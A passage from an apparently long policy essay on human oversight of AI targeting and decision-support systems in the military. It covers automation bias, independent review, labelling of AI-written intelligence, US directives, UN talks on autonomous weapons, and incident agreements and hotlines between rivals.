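Another approach is to have people record their own judgment before the software shows its answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first. As a group, the three designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. An armed force that chose software based on users' preferences might therefore pick a more dangerous version.

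Having people record their own judgment before they see an AI's advice can make them reject good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from AI. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

The experiments on military tasks suggest a more serious limit to judging first. The West Point cadets, the nine-country sample and Holbrook's drone operators all answered before they received advice, but the cadets still followed some wrong advice, and Holbrook's participants usually changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Judging first therefore helps mainly when people have enough evidence to justify keeping their first answer.

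### When does a second reviewer help?

A second reviewer helps a great deal if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, but very little if both rely on the same faulty record. If each reviewer misses 10% of wrong targets and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both (10% × 10%). If both read the same outdated database, they will tend to miss the same targets, and the share that gets past both will stay close to 10%.

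The table starts with 100 wrong targets, and each reviewer misses ten of them. In the second row, a shared record hides five from every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses another five.

| Errors hidden by the shared record | Missed by two reviewers | Missed by three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

If reviewers can't detect eight errors from the record they share, adding a third or even a tenth reviewer does almost nothing to catch them. A new satellite image could expose all eight, so a headquarters with spare staff should give the second reviewer a different source before adding a third reviewer. Two AI models that read the same file aren't independent reviewers either.

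Independent checks take time. Ten teams reviewing 1,000 targets a day around the clock have about 14 minutes per target. If every target needed two separate reviews, each review could take only about seven minutes. A headquarters could reserve the second review for targets where a mistake would do the most harm, such as sites near a neutral border or missile units that might have nuclear weapons.

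Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each attack that uses AI-generated targets. This would discourage reviewers from assuming that someone else has checked. But that person should also have the power to delay a strike. Otherwise, they could be blamed for a mistake they had no power to prevent.

### Labels on intelligence written with AI

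Labelling intelligence that AI has analysed can change decisions. The experts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiments were more cautious about such intelligence. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship might have asked for the evidence sooner if the report had included a note that a chatbot identified the cargo.

A useful AI label would specify which claim in a report came from AI and whether anyone had checked it. If a label read "A chatbot identified the cargo. No analyst has compared this with the manifest," a commander would know to have the manifest checked. A general label such as "AI assisted in this report" would soon become useless, because analysts use AI to translate, summarise and format, and almost every report would carry it.

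Labels could also lead officers to dismiss a correct warning (algorithm aversion). Noting who checked the claim reduces that danger, since an officer can then trust a finding that an analyst has confirmed.

### Slower approval when the target can wait

A strong objection to any rule that slows every strike is that delay can lead to deaths, for instance if a missile launcher escapes. An invented example compares the harm from delay with the benefit of checking.

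Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, and an extra hour of checking would expose 16 of them. If the targets are warehouses, perhaps one of the 980 genuine ones will lose its military value in that hour. If they are mobile launchers and half of them move, the attacker will lose the chance to hit 490 genuine ones. The extra hour is clearly worthwhile for the warehouses, but the attacker may have to accept a shorter check for the launchers.

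Commanders could get around a rule like this by calling every target urgent. To prevent that, a headquarters could record the reason for each urgent strike and later examine a sample of the targets. If most of them had been in the same place for a week, the strikes were urgent only because of the commander's schedule. The records would also show which units regularly skip checks, before a mistake exposes the habit.

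### What rules apply to American forces?

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, training and displays that trained operators can easily understand. The president's deadline for updating the directive was 3 September 2026.

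Kahn reads "human judgment" as a policy that covers all military uses of AI. But the directive's requirements apply to weapons, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend them to decision-support systems. They propose a careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage, records that auditors can examine, and a legal review of the software as a means of warfare. These rules would cover the Minab strike because Maven helped produce targets. They might not cover the chatbot that misread the ship's cargo, unless the directive defined decision support broadly enough to include ordinary intelligence questions.

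A 2024 rule came closer to covering the ship case. The Biden administration published a framework alongside National Security Memorandum 25 that barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless readers could tell that it was. The word "solely" left a gap, since an analyst who edited a chatbot's answer might not have had to add a warning. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, but Hegseth could order better labels without waiting for Congress.

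Besides the certification rule, ARI has proposed to Congress the five-second minimum for human decisions about attacks by autonomous weapons, which commanders could waive.

ARI argues that time pressure and automation bias lead supervisors to approve a system's decisions without scrutiny, and it presents five seconds as the minimum that could prevent this. The obvious objection is that five seconds is still too short. In that time an operator can stop a plainly mistaken attack, such as one on a friendly ship they can see, but can't look up an airliner's schedule or open an old satellite image. The limit could also slow an exchange between two swarms, but only if both sides had one.

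Human approval does more good when the law also requires the conditions that let a reviewer refuse. The reviewer needs evidence that didn't come from the machine, enough time to read it, and commanders who don't punish a reasonable refusal. A legislature can't easily control how commanders react, but it can require the Pentagon to report how often reviewers reject the machine's recommendations. A rejection rate of zero over thousands of targets would be a clear warning that the review isn't working.

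### The 2023 declaration and the UN talks

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is the international text that deals most directly with automation bias in decision support. It calls for governments to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias" (quoted in Kahn and colleagues' West Point study). Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but China and Russia had not. It is not legally binding, and each government decides what counts as enough training.

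The UN talks cover a narrower range of technology. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Under a May 2025 draft from the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, states would "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. By December, the group's *Rolling text* (2025) had changed this to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible". The new wording puts more emphasis on training and design, but it drops the explicit request to look for the bias once a system is in use.

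Both versions used "should", which places a weaker demand on governments than "shall". Stop Killer Robots, the campaign group that published *Box IV* (2026), wanted negotiators to turn the text into a binding treaty. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, the chair deleted a paragraph elsewhere in the draft because some countries rejected "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken duties they already had.

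According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation praised the provision on automation bias that was still in the draft in the group's final week. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also thought that the report failed to reflect all the progress in the talks, but considered it a good enough basis for treaty negotiations.

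The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

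*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority made concessions through the final night. By 3:30 in the morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. Løvold supports a treaty, but JURIST reports the same result. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

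### Do the rules cover software that only advises?

A binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover most decision-support systems. The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Software that recommends a target to an officer, who then orders a strike, seems to fall outside this description.

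EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out a possible exception. Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated", but the final wording requires only that they operate together. An analysis program that can feed targets to an autonomous weapon system could therefore count as part of it, even at times when people approve every strike. Its owner might have to review its legality before using it. The governments that agreed on the wording may not have intended this, so they could well dispute it later.

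| Rule | Status | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Binds the US military | Not software that only recommends |
| Framework published with National Security Memorandum 25 | The memorandum has been revoked | Yes, including some AI-written intelligence |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Voluntary | Yes |
| UN expert group's 2026 report | Not binding | Possibly, if the software can feed an autonomous weapon |
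| ARI's five-second minimum | A proposal to Congress | No |
| ARI's certification rule | A proposal to Congress | Yes, for AI systems the Pentagon buys |

Russia's argument that existing law is enough is partly persuasive. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, whether a person or a machine recommended it. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. However, a commander who plans 1,000 strikes a day reduces how much checking is feasible, and the protocol sets no minimum time or number of sources for verifying a target.

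The laws of war are meant to limit suffering, not to prevent escalation. A US strike on a Chinese missile unit could be lawful and harm no civilians, but still convince Beijing that the United States was destroying China's nuclear forces. To avoid this, a government needs rules about which lawful targets are too dangerous to attack without approval from its political leaders.

Some parts of the UN draft could still help prevent a flash war. The December text asked states to limit how long and where autonomous weapons operate and how many attacks they make, and to ensure that people can switch them off in time. If two opposing swarms could each make only three attacks before a person had to renew their permission, the exchange would stop after six attacks.

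### Incident agreements and hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years of harassment between their ships and aircraft. It required crews to keep clear of the other side's formations and to use recognised signals when manoeuvring nearby, and it barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. The two navies also agreed to exchange information about incidents and to meet every year, which let officers settle most complaints without involving their political leaders.

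American officials credited the agreement with reducing dangerous encounters, but its effect is hard to isolate because relations between the two countries also improved in the early 1970s. The agreement didn't prevent every deliberate confrontation. In 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow objected to their route.

*AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could require a drone to turn away when it receives an agreed signal, or ban it from pointing a targeting radar at the other side's aircraft. It could also set out in advance what evidence a government will share after an accident. As the earlier calculation showed, access to a system's records should persuade a victim far more than an excuse would, but a government is unlikely to improvise such an offer during a crisis.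 A neutral inspector could examine the records without giving the victim a copy that shows how to fool the system.

Keeping armed drones away from borders would give people more time to react. India and Pakistan agreed in 1991 to keep combat aircraft at least ten kilometres from each other's airspace. If armed drones on both sides of a border stayed behind the same limit, they would be at least 20 kilometres apart, and a drone flying at 50 metres per second would need nearly seven minutes to cover that distance. A missile flying at one kilometre per second would need only 20 seconds, so the limit would do much less to slow a missile exchange. The fighting in May 2025 shows that such agreements don't restrain governments that have decided to attack.

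A hotline is useful only if someone with authority answers it. In May 2025 Pakistan's director of military operations had to wait several hours to speak to his Indian counterpart. Even a ten-minute wait would be too long if automated systems were exchanging fire every ten seconds, because they would have done so 60 times before the call connected. Governments would need to limit the weapons beforehand and use the hotline to prevent another round of fighting.

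American and Chinese security experts have proposed nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks, according to a September 2026 headline in The Straits Times. Nuclear agreements have included limits on weapons as well as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests. Hotlines and notices are easier to copy for AI, because neither government would have to count or inspect the other's software. A hotline might be most urgently needed in a case like the Chinese ship, where American officers could have asked Beijing about the cargo before sending a boarding party. China might have lied, but a quick offer to open the containers would have been useful evidence.

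### Can rivals trust each other to keep an agreement?

Agreements work best when each side can see whether the other is keeping them. Radar can detect a drone that crosses an agreed line, but outsiders can't see how long an officer spends checking a target. An inspector who examined a weapon's code would have to trust that nobody changed it afterward.

The game about the race for speed shows how much detection matters. Suppose two rivals play it every month for a year under an agreement to keep their human checks. A side that secretly cuts its checks gains 1 point a month until the other finds out. After that, both cut their checks and each loses 3 points a month. The cheater comes out ahead only if it stays undetected for more than nine months, because at nine months the 9 points it has gained equal the 9 it will lose over the remaining three. A rival would probably notice a drone too close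 to a border within days, but it might not discover a cut in checking time during the whole war.

This is a problem for the battlefield pauses that the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation based on things like the number of fighters, fronts and types of weapon involved. If the measure rose too fast, software on both sides would halt or reduce attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. The centre cites the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. Chemical inspectors can visit factories and take samples, but no comparable test would prove that a secret weapon would pause when required.

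The pauses could also favour an aggressor, who might seize an island in the first hour and then benefit from the halt in fighting. The centre replies that the measure could account for subtler aggression and let defenders respond in proportion. It concedes that a defender might suffer short-term defeats but thinks avoiding a wider war matters more. Few governments would agree in advance to lose territory this way, so such a treaty looks unlikely between serious rivals.

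A government can adopt much of the same protection alone, without inspecting anyone else's software. It can program its automated systems to respond to an attack with less force than the attacker used, or to intercept incoming weapons and leave retaliation to people. As the model of a spiral showed, one side's smaller responses can be enough to make an exchange die out.

Many officers will still worry that restraint gives an advantage to a less careful enemy. Sometimes it does, particularly against fast-moving targets, so most of these proposals make exceptions for urgent defence. But better checks also help a force whatever the enemy does, because they stop it from wasting missiles on decoys and shooting down friendly aircraft.
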